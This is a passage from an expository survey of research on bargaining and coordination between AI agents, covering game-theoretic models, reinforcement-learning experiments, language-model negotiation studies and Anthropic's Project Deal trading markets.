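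Fearon's 1998 model of international agreements concerns a different kind of foresight: how much states value the future. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a long shared future makes an agreement easier to enforce. But states will also live with the terms for longer, so they have more reason to hold out for better ones.

Suppose two states can choose between a treaty that gives the first state 60 a year and the second 40, and one that reverses the shares. Until they agree, both get nothing. A state that discounts the future by 10% a year would wait up to about four years for the better treaty rather than accept the worse one now. At a discount rate of 1%, it would wait up to about forty years. If each state is unsure when the other will give in, both may hold out. In the symmetric equilibrium, they take an average of 2.5 years to agree at a 10% discount rate and 25 years at 1%.

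At either rate, the delay wastes a fifth of what the treaty is worth to the states, so by that measure they are no worse off for being patient. But anyone else who needs the treaty, such as people affected by an arms race, has to wait ten times as long. Rubinstein's patient bargainers avoid such delays because each knows exactly what the other will accept. Fearon found some support for his argument in trade and arms control negotiations, where he thinks it may help explain damaging standoffs.

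AI agents that can bind themselves to an agreement, and check that others are bound too, don't need the prospect of future dealings to enforce it. They would still have a reason to hold out for better terms, and the longer the terms will last, the stronger that reason is. Patient agents would therefore have the most to gain from holding out over a permanent division of resources. A shorter deal would make each negotiation less important, but the agents would have to bargain again when it expired.

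## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent plays a game many times and gradually changes its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, to earn more reward. Two agents that learn together can develop habits that work only with each other. Researchers check for this by comparing agents' results in self-play, where they play with the partners they trained with, and in cross-play, where they play with partners from separate training runs. Bargaining between agents built by different companies would be a case of cross-play.

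Stastny and colleagues made this comparison in 2021 to test whether normative disagreement causes separately trained agents to fail. Earlier researchers had trained agents to negotiate but had not paired agents from separate training runs.

### Four games and two training methods

Two of the games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Both therefore do best if they each collect only coins of their own colour.

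The other two games are bargaining problems. One repeats the lopsided concert game, in which Bach gives Alice 4 and Bob 1, while Stravinsky gives them 2 each. The other is an asymmetric Coin Game. The players must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and it benefits one of them more. A "disagreement coin" is available only to the player of its colour. Always taking cooperation coins gives the largest total payoff, but a rule that also values equality lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a disagreement coin.

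The first training method is LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". A LOLA learner estimates how a change in its own policy will affect what its partner learns next, whereas an ordinary learner treats its partner's policy as fixed. The LOLA learner favours changes that push its partner to act in ways that benefit the learner, but it is not given a rule for dividing the gains.

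The second method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, does start from a rule for measuring joint welfare. It trains a cooperative policy that maximises this measure and a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward. The agent cooperates until it detects a defection, then punishes for a time. Stastny and colleagues gave some agents the utilitarian rule and others an inequality-averse rule, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards.

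To compare games with different payoffs, they used a normalised score:

score = the largest value, over the rules w being studied, of [w(result) − w(failure)] / [w(best) − w(failure)].

If Alice and Bob always go to Stravinsky, they get 80% of the largest possible total, but they score 1 because this is the best possible result under the inequality-averse rule. They also score 1 if they always go to Bach, and 0 if they always miss each other.

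### Results in self-play and cross-play

In the two social dilemmas, agents usually kept cooperating with partners from other runs. In the bargaining games, scores fell slightly in cross-play when both agents had the same rule and sharply when their rules differed.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft of the work by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives average payoffs for the concert game from 40 training runs.

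| Agents in the concert game | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequality-averse, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequality-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| Both LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |

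Agents with different rules got nothing because they kept going to different concerts and had no way to respond to the disagreement. They weren't punishing each other, since the tit-for-tat method doesn't count the other agent's choice as a defection in this game.

The LOLA agents lost about half their payoffs in cross-play, although nobody had given them different rules. Some pairs had learned to always go to Bach, some to always go to Stravinsky, and some to alternate. This supports Torges's point that a single training procedure can produce incompatible rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where LOLA pairs had only one obvious way to cooperate, the agents all cooperated in cross-play.

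In the asymmetric Coin Game, separately trained tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 when both were utilitarian and 0.95 when both were inequality-averse. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 when the agent in the favoured position was the utilitarian one, and 0.92 when the rules were swapped. In the low-scoring pair, the utilitarian agent probably treats its partner's taking of disagreement coins as defection and punishes it, which Stastny and colleagues did observe agents doing. With the rules swapped, the favoured agent would probably tolerate its partner taking those coins, but its utilitarian partner doesn't want them. Alice and Bob's demands for the data centre were also compatible when each used the rule that favoured the other. Developers who each choose the rule that favours their own agent would produce the low-scoring pair.

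Some of the contrast between rules comes from how the researchers selected and labelled agents. In the concert game, utilitarian training sometimes produced the egalitarian outcome, and the researchers discarded those agents. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all LOLA agents learned something close to an egalitarian rule. The researchers labelled agents "utilitarian" if they were slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome, and pairs with different labels did little worse than pairs with the same label. The strongest evidence about conflicting rules therefore comes from agents whose developers chose the rules.

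The agents were also very simple. In the concert game, a LOLA agent's policy depended only on what both players did in the previous round. The agents knew each other's payoffs, which real negotiators often don't, and they couldn't talk or toss a shared coin. The experiments did not vary general capabilities, such as reasoning or predicting a partner, so they can't show whether more capable agents would fail less often. But they do show that a method that cooperates well in the Prisoner's Dilemma can still bargain badly, as DiGiovanni's distinction would suggest. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls choosing between such rules "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser", so a stronger learning algorithm wouldn't by itself remove the disagreement.

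### Agents that can switch rules

Stastny and colleagues also built what they call norm-adaptive agents, which can follow different rules in different circumstances. Their version modifies the tit-for-tat method.

1. The developer gives the agent a set of acceptable rules, and the agent starts with one of them.
2. If its partner behaves differently from what this rule requires, the agent first checks whether the partner is simply following another rule.
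3. If so, the agent draws a new rule from its own set instead of punishing.
4. If the partner is really defecting, the agent punishes it as before.

Suppose Alice's agent accepts both rules and starts with the utilitarian one, while Bob's accepts only the inequality-averse one. Her agent redraws until it gets the inequality-averse rule, and from then on they meet at Stravinsky. If both agents accept both rules and redraw at even odds after every clash, they need two attempts on average to match. But if Alice's agent accepts only the utilitarian rule and Bob's only the inequality-averse one, neither can switch. In the concert game experiments, the agents failed to coordinate only when they accepted no rule in common. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the score of the worst pairing rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when one player became flexible, and to 0.91 when the other did.

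But flexibility has a drawback, which the draft illustrates with a simple protocol. Before playing the concert game, the agents announce which rules they accept. If they have any rules in common, they pick one of those at random.

| | Bob accepts only the utilitarian rule | Bob accepts only the inequality-averse rule | Bob accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice accepts only the utilitarian rule | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
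| Alice accepts only the inequality-averse rule | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Alice accepts both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If Bob accepts both rules, Alice gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by insisting on the utilitarian rule. If Alice accepts both, Bob gets 1.5 by doing the same and 2 by insisting on the inequality-averse rule. If each insists on the rule they prefer, they get nothing. If Alice expects Bob either to insist on his preferred rule or to accept both, she does better by insisting whenever she puts the chance that he will insist below one third, the same threshold as in the game with demands of 60 and 40. So the agents still have to bargain over which rules to accept. They would also disagree about the odds for choosing between two shared rules, as Stastny and colleagues acknowledge. In a pure coordination game, by contrast, neither agent loses anything by accepting both options.

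Replacing a single rule with a set that includes it leaves neither agent worse off if the partner accepts only one rule. The 2021 paper omits this condition, but the table shows that Alice gets 3 instead of 4 if she becomes flexible towards a partner who already is.

An appendix to the paper shows that some of this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose that two agents who follow the same rule are in equilibrium. Then, if Alice's utilitarian agent meets Bob's inequality-averse agent, Alice can't get more than 2 per round. Otherwise, she would also gain by switching to her utilitarian policy when both agents were supposed to follow the inequality-averse rule, so that pair wouldn't be in equilibrium. By the same argument, Bob can't get more than 1. Each therefore gets at most what they would have got by conceding, which is also the minimum that the theorem on safe Pareto improvements guarantees.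 They could reach this limit by going to each concert together a third of the time and to different concerts the rest of the time. An agent that did better than this with partners who follow other rules would give them a reason to exploit it.

### Later work on separately trained agents

Agents may learn habits that work only with their training partners, and this concern led to a field called zero-shot coordination. As *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains, developers in this setting agree on a learning method, train their agents separately, and then have them play together without practice. The cooperative card game Hanabi is a standard example. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), Hanabi policies that score well together fail with separately trained partners.

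Most of this work studies pure coordination, because it gives all the agents the same goal. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) calls that setup unrealistic, but still assumes that cooperating agents will probably share their main objective and differ only in the extra rewards that guide their training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), in which language models write the policies, also uses fully cooperative games.

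Their remedies may not carry over to bargaining. One method, Other-Play, randomly swaps equivalent options during training so that agents can't rely on an arbitrary preference for one of them. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) extends it to agents with different rewards, but those agents choose between two interchangeable guesses. In the lopsided concert game, swapping Bach and Stravinsky changes what the players can earn, so Other-Play has no symmetry to use.

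*ConventionPlay* (2026) trains an agent to detect whether its partner can adapt. If the partner can, the agent keeps signalling the more valuable convention instead of conforming to what the partner first did. This helps both agents when they share a payoff. If each valued a different convention, an agent that behaved this way would be insisting on its own favourite, and two such agents might both refuse to give way.

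Agents trained separately can still develop compatible habits. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five separate runs did about as well with each other as with partners from their own run. All five runs used the same training recipe, so pairing their drivers is more like pairing agents that share a rule than pairing agents from rival developers.

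### Learners that keep adapting

The 2021 agents had stopped learning by the time they met. In *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026) instead simulated learners that kept adjusting to each other. The learners played a version of Bach or Stravinsky in which each player gets 1 at their favourite concert and 0.1 at the other. The paper compared two algorithms. One has a stronger theoretical guarantee of long-run performance but learns about half as fast in this game.

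Over 100 simulations of 1,000 rounds, the faster learner averaged 0.70 and the slower one 0.36. These averages imply that they met at the faster learner's favourite concert in about 67% of rounds, met at the other concert in 29%, and missed each other in 4%. The faster learner settled on its favourite while the slower one was still experimenting, so the slower one adapted to it. When Xu and colleagues equalised the learning speeds, the averages were 0.53 and 0.55. Learning faster therefore moved value from the slower agent to the faster one but barely changed the total. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), a loss-averse learner likewise never did better than a differently designed opponent in this kind of game.

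Continued learning can prevent clashes, but only if the agents survive their early mistakes. In *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024), Levi, Lu and colleagues argue that LOLA and similar methods approximate the strategy of a player who moves first and expects the other to make the best reply. In Chicken, such a player dares because it expects the other to swerve, which would give the daring player a payoff of 1. If both players reason this way, they crash, and each loses 100 in this version of the game.

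Levi and colleagues had each agent maximise something other than its own reward. Maximising the smaller of the two payoffs worked in Chicken but not in Bach or Stravinsky. Minimising the gap between the payoffs worked in Bach or Stravinsky, but in another game it did worse than maximising the smaller payoff. They know of no single rule that works in every game, so they built an agent that tries three objectives over repeated episodes and learns which one earns it the most. In Chicken, it learned to be greedy towards a simple learner that adapted to it, and to use a mixture of the two fairer rules with a copy of itself. This improves on the fixed rules and doesn't require the agent to be altruistic. But the copies learned over many episodes, with their strategies reset after each one, and two agents that meet only once couldn't learn this way.

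*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that pressure between adaptable agents can also lead to cooperation. Agents were trained in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each played half its games against other learners and half against a varied set of fixed strategies, without being told which it was facing, so it had to work out how its partner was playing and adjust within the game. A new agent trained against one of these adaptable agents learned to extort it into cooperating on unfair terms. But when two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and they ended up cooperating. Agents learned to defect if they trained without the varied partners or knew in advance whom they were facing.

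These agents learned to be flexible from experience, but this still made them exploitable. Mutual pressure worked in a game with one obvious cooperative outcome, but Weis and colleagues did not test it in a bargaining problem. In an asymmetric game, each agent could push towards a different efficient outcome. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends this work to language models by training one model to influence what its partner learns. That model earned more than its partner in every game tested, and in one game the partner earned less than it would have from mutual defection.

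## Experiments with language models

A language model can bargain without first practising the game. Researchers describe the situation in a written prompt, and the model replies with a message, an offer or a move. These experiments measure whether the agents agree, how much joint value they realise, and how they divide it. In this section, "capability" means a model's general strength, judged by its size, generation or price tier, except where an experiment varied something narrower.

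### Whether agents agree

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play small games repeatedly with each other and with simple fixed strategies. The models did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games that reward self-interest, and worse in games that require coordination. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 always defected after its partner had defected once. In Bach or Stravinsky (usually called Battle of the Sexes), it failed to adopt the simple convention of alternating between the two options.

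With the payoffs used earlier, two players who take turns average 2.5 each per round, the same as with a shared coin toss. If Bob alternates while Alice always goes to Bach, they meet only every other round, so she averages 1.5 and he averages 1. Once both players expect to take turns, they don't need threats to keep doing so, because a player who expects the other at Stravinsky this round does best to go there too.

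People sometimes manage to take turns. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone with a related game, in which two players must choose different options and one option pays more. Turn-taking became substantially more common when each player could watch the other moving towards an option before either had committed. For AI agents, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) predicts that short-sighted methods will generally fail to reach a particular cooperative pattern of turn-taking, but that its own method will succeed once something has made it easier to choose among the possible patterns.

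Some later models coordinated better than GPT-4. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the end of repeated play, and GPT-4o reached a moderate level. Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated despite its size.

The widest comparison is Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which adapted Akata's prompts to 25 models and 38 games. In the coordination games, every model's success rate was between 62% and 85%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation depended more on which company had trained the model than on the model's size or generation. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative from one generation to the next, while Google's models became more cooperative. The coordination figures don't show how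 well each model handles a conflict of interest, because they combine Bach or Stravinsky with games such as the Stag Hunt, where the players want the same outcome.

Affonso's models also played the Nash demand game. When they played each other, their average demands were mostly between 32% and 51%. Demands that low are seldom incompatible, but they can waste value, since two agents that each ask for 32% leave 36% unclaimed. Models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not ask for less here, which fits DiGiovanni's view that success with one kind of problem is poor evidence about the other. The 16 models that played each other were mostly cheaper ones. The nine strongest played only against fixed strategies, once in each condition.

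The strongest current models make few strategic errors in games that have a known solution. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested models against exact equilibrium play in 27 games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose a best available move 99% of the time, and other frontier models also broke even against equilibrium play. In Bach or Stravinsky, however, a model with this skill still has to guess which option its partner will choose.

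Agents that can talk and revise their offers nearly always agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (Qwen). In each negotiation, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be around 80 units or around 40, while the seller thinks the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. If they haven't agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing.

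In the main experiment, nine models each negotiated with a copy of themselves, and 98.9% of the negotiations ended in a deal. The rate was 100% for the companies' strongest models and 96.8% for the weakest of the three tiers. Even when the agents could exchange only numbers, they agreed 96.4% of the time. Liang and Xu also paired the strongest models from different companies, and these pairs agreed in all 1,440 negotiations.

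But the weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although the prompt told both agents to refuse them. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the strongest. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that don't reason step by step before answering, made most of the bad deals. Their agreement rate is therefore high partly because they failed to refuse contracts they should have refused.

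### How much joint value they realise

Liang and Xu compared the models with a Bayesian benchmark, which is how perfectly rational agents would bargain if the seller didn't know the level of demand. The table gives joint value as a percentage of the most the two sides could have earned together.

| | Agreement | Average rounds | Joint value before delay costs | Joint value after delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
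| Strongest tier | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest tier | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

As in Rubinstein's bargaining model, each side had a discount factor, known to both agents, that reduced the value of a deal with each round of delay. A side with a factor of 0.9 keeps 81% of the value of a deal reached in the third round, while a side with a factor of 0.4 keeps 16%. Stronger language models wrote better contracts and realised more of the joint value before discounting, but they took longer to agree, and the losses from delay cancelled this advantage.

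The penalties for delay are part of the experimental design, and Liang and Xu call the figures that include them a stress test. Language models exchange a round of messages in seconds, so in practice another round may reduce the value of a deal very little. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompt and the payoffs, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.4 to 4.0 rounds, with no detectable change in joint value. For agents that negotiate this quickly, 95.4% is probably the better guide. The lower figure matters more if a person has to approve each offer, or if something of value is shrinking while the agents talk.

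Much of the delay began with the opening offer. In the benchmark, a seller that moves first makes an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer in the next round. Models playing the seller instead opened with about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason shortened its negotiations but had no significant effect on joint value before delay costs or on how the two sides divided it.

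The effect of capability is also less general than the averages suggest. Google's weakest model in the experiment, Gemini-2.5-Flash, realised 98.7% of the joint value, about as much as the strongest models. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B realised 84.6% and 89.8%, which lowered the average for their tier. The experiment's main factors together explain only 7% of the variation in joint value, and capability accounts for about two thirds of that 7%. In this task, once a model is competent enough, further improvements add little because there is little left to gain.

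Other tasks leave more room for improvement. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, IUI 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. If Alice values a blue chip at $0.20 and Bob values it at $0.90, she gains $0.30 and he gains $0.40 when she trades it for one of his green chips. Each player made three proposals, which the others could accept or refuse.

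In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62% of the largest possible gains and groups of people achieved 59%. Purpose-built Bayesian agents, which tracked what the others' values could be, achieved 74% to 80% across the versions. Even ideal bargainers probably couldn't reach 100%, since Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem limits what players with private values can achieve.

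The groups reached these totals in different ways. GPT-4o proposed cautious trades that gave the other side a good deal, and the other players usually accepted. People made offers that looked fairer but were refused more often. The Bayesian agents asked for a lot and were often refused, but each refusal ruled out some of the valuations another player might have, so the agents could aim later proposals better. A high acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to joint value when agents can try again. Asking for a lot would be riskier if a refusal ended the negotiation. The Bayesian agents' advantage came from a narrow skill that Qian and colleagues built for this game. The experiment also never put different kinds of player in the same game.

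More sophisticated agents can also do worse as a group. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven very small language models compete for a shared resource, such as charging points for electric cars. In every round, each agent either tried to use the resource or held back, without knowing how many agents the resource could serve. If there was room for everyone who tried, those agents won the round. Otherwise, the agents that held back won. The game resembles Chicken with many drivers, because every agent loses if they all try to use the resource.

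Johnson compared a simple population of agents sharing a limited resource with others that combined different models, learned from their rewards or formed groups with similar agents. When the resource could serve fewer than half the agents, the simple population overloaded it least often. When it could serve more than about 60% of them, the most sophisticated populations brought overload close to zero. Agents that learn and form groups tend to act together, so a group of three fits when there is room for four but overloads the resource when there is room for only two. With room for one agent, the group-forming population overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, although some of its members still won 84% of the time.

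The comparison favours the simple population because Johnson set its agents to try with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, but did not give the other agents that probability. With room for one, each of the seven simple agents tries one time in seven, so two or more try in only 26% of rounds. "Sophistication" here means variety, learning and grouping rather than general capability, and the largest model has only 410 million parameters. However, Johnson reports that Mori and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same game and found that larger models did worse.

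Better rules may help such agents more than better reasoning would. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, varied the two separately in artificial groups. Institutions helped when a group had trouble turning its members' knowledge into usable shared information. They lost their advantage when agents couldn't check the information, or when stronger agents could work it out for themselves. A published rota would prevent overload in Johnson's game if the agents followed it, but they would have to bargain over the order if some places were better than others.

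### Who gets the value

A more capable agent can get a larger share of the gains from a deal without increasing the total. Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 bargain with the weaker GPT-5-mini, with each model playing both seller and buyer. GPT-5.2 got 65% of the gains as the seller and 52% as the buyer, averaging 59%. As the seller, it held out longer than GPT-5-mini did in the same role. The total gains were about the same as when each model played a copy of itself, so the stronger model's advantage came at the weaker one's expense. In Project Deal, an experiment in which AI agents traded on behalf of Anthropic's employees, stronger agents also got better prices.

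Differences between companies' models are harder to attribute to capability. Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max are each their maker's strongest model in the experiment, but averaged over both roles, Gemini got 57% of the gains against the other two, GPT got 49% and Qwen got 44%. Gemini often opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the gains, while GPT reasoned more about fair splits. These results would have been hard to predict from self-play. When Qwen3-Max played itself, the buyer got 91% of the gains, but against the other models, Qwen got about 60% as a buyer and 27% as a seller.

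The patience that the prompt assigned to each agent mattered more than capability or company. In the pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the seller was much more patient to about 67% when the buyer was. Rubinstein's model predicts this direction, but the language models split more evenly than rational agents would. Across all nine models in self-play, the buyer got 40% where the benchmark was 13%, and 71% where the benchmark was 91%.

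In an earlier experiment, models ignored this kind of leverage. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gives the whole gain to the buyer.

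Shah and colleagues then gave one side or the other better outside options and more time, which should have improved that side's price, but the models did not adjust consistently. With a detailed description of the house, two copies of o4-mini typically settled at $235,000 when the buyer was in the stronger position, the worst price for the buyer. These errors shifted money between the two sides without reducing the total. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but a test of four small models from one company can't support so broad a claim. Liang and Xu's models did respond to differences in patience, though their experiment included no outside options.

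Knowing what the other side wants doesn't necessarily get an agent a larger share. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026), two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as the price, delivery date and warranty. An agent that knows its partner's priorities can give way on a term that matters little to it and ask for something it values more in return. To test this, the researchers gave one agent, both agents or neither a ranked list of the partner's preferences.

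When only the seller had the list, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither agent had one. Agents with a list identified their partner's priorities early and accurately in their reasoning, but then made concessions on those priorities without getting enough in return. The final deal depended much more on the first price either agent mentioned than on what the two sides valued.

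Giving both agents the list raised their combined score only slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each agent's ideal deal is worth 1. Cosentino and colleagues also had the agents state before every offer what they would give and what they wanted in return. This made individual offers look more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. They repeated the experiments with another model, DeepSeek-R1.

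*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), an early test based on the board game Diplomacy, found a similar weakness. Its language-model agents achieved high joint welfare but could be exploited. Such agents give up value by being too accommodating, whereas sceptics worry that capable agents will push too hard. GPT-5.2 did push GPT-5-mini harder by holding out for longer, but the two still agreed every time.

### What these experiments leave out

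Small changes in the prompt can alter the results. When Liang and Xu stopped the agents from exchanging messages, the buyer's share in negotiations between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 42% to 51%. In the house sale with a strong buyer, removing the description of the house lowered o4-mini's typical price from $235,000 to $225,000. Real users will also write different prompts. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the prompts for their own agents, and the outcomes varied more than in negotiations between people.

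Many of the experiments also paired a model with a copy of itself, which makes the two sides more likely to have compatible habits. Liang and Xu's pairings of models from different companies are the best evidence against the worry that such agents will fail to agree. But those agents were bargaining over money, and each could move a little towards the other in every round. In the supply-chain experiment, a seller that thinks 60% is fair and a buyer that thinks 50% is fair can still settle on 55%. None of these agents was committed to a principle, unlike Stastny and colleagues' agents with conflicting rules, which got nothing in the concert game.

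Neither agent had made a binding commitment, so when Gemini opened by claiming 90% of the gains, it could lower its claim after a refusal. The agents in the 60/40 game can't do this. The high agreement rates are therefore good evidence about open-ended negotiation but weak evidence about commitment races.

The patience that an owner writes into an agent's prompt is the nearest thing to a commitment in these experiments. An owner can instruct an agent to act as if delay reduces its payoff less than it really does, and in this experiment the other agent learns of the setting and takes it as true. When the seller's real discount factor was 0.7 and the buyer was prompted with 0.9, seven of the nine models earned more on average as sellers if they were also prompted with 0.9. Each owner may therefore have a reason to exaggerate its patience before knowing what the other has done. Liang and Xu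 varied one side's setting at a time and leave the case where both owners choose strategically to future work.

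## Markets in which AI agents trade for people

The owners and goods in Liang and Xu's experiment were imaginary. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when the AI company let 69 employees in its San Francisco office trade their own belongings through AI agents.

Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted ads, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system without consulting their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees met afterwards to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

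Anthropic ran three more markets at the same time with the same people and goods. In two of the four, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People actually exchanged goods in only one market, an all-Opus one, and nobody knew which it was until after a survey about all four.

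### What the stronger model was worth

Anthropic estimated how a person's results changed when their agent was Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect.

| Result | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
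| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The price effects are large compared with the median price of $12, but imprecise. The p-values imply that the true advantage is plausibly between about 30 cents and $5 for sellers, and between about 50 cents and $4.40 for buyers. In the most striking case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Only completed deals have prices, and Anthropic notes that its estimates may be too high if Opus agents also found better opportunities. According to a blog post by dgallitelli summarising the study's technical appendix, Anthropic didn't register its analysis in advance and hasn't released the data.

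People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as people with Opus did, with both averages near the middle of the scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. That difference isn't statistically significant, but it is only weak evidence that people saw no difference, because the split would have had to be at least 20 to 8 to reach significance. Still, the survey showed them the results from all four markets, while someone using a single agent in a real market would have nothing to compare it with.

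### A larger share or a larger total

The price advantages are transfers between buyers and sellers. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects nearly cancel and the price rises by only 23 cents. If Opus costs $2 more per deal, each side still has a reason to switch, because before that cost a seller gains $2.68 by using it and a buyer gains $2.45, whatever the other side uses. But if both switch, both end up worse off than if they had kept Haiku, since each spends $2 more and the price barely moves. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, unless stronger agents also find deals that weaker ones miss.

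The extra deals could be a sign that they do. dgallitelli reports how many deals each combination of models made in the mixed markets. These counts and Anthropic's total of 782 deals across all four markets are enough to work out the rest of the table. Each deal counts once for the buyer and once for the seller, and the last two rows assume that half the people had each model.

| Market | Deals | Deals per person |
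|---|---|---|
| All Opus, with real exchanges | 186 | 5.4 |
| All Opus, without real exchanges | 232 | 6.7 |
| Mixed, average of the two | 182 | 5.3 |
| People with Opus in the mixed markets | | 6.2 |
| People with Haiku in the mixed markets | | 4.4 |

Opus agents made about as many deals in the mixed markets as in the all-Opus ones, while Haiku agents made fewer. This suggests that Haiku agents missed trades that Opus agents would have found. If Opus agents had instead taken those deals from Haiku agents, they should have made more deals in the mixed markets. But the difference between the all-Opus and mixed markets may be due to chance, because their averages differ by 27 deals, while the two all-Opus markets differ from each other by 46.

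A trade creates value only if the buyer wants the item more than the seller does, so the number of deals also doesn't measure the value created. One agent, for example, bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic's data are good evidence that stronger agents got a larger share of the gains from trade, but only suggestive evidence that they increased the combined gains, which Anthropic doesn't report.

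In a later experiment without prices, 201 Anthropic employees in six offices swapped books through their agents, according to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure that everyone went home with a book. The second, cooperative group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. On a score based on a ranking by Claude, Opus agents did 0.12 better than Haiku agents, while ruthless agents did only 0.02 better than cooperative ones. Two people who each prefer the other's book both gain from a swap, so the stronger agents' advantage needn't have come at anyone's expense. But Clubic's figures compare groups of agents and don't show whether stronger agents raised the total score.

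### How much instructions matter

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a large competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini but had different instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. This produced about 120,000 negotiations, and NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* gives a later count of more than 180,000. Another model rated how warm and how dominant each prompt was.

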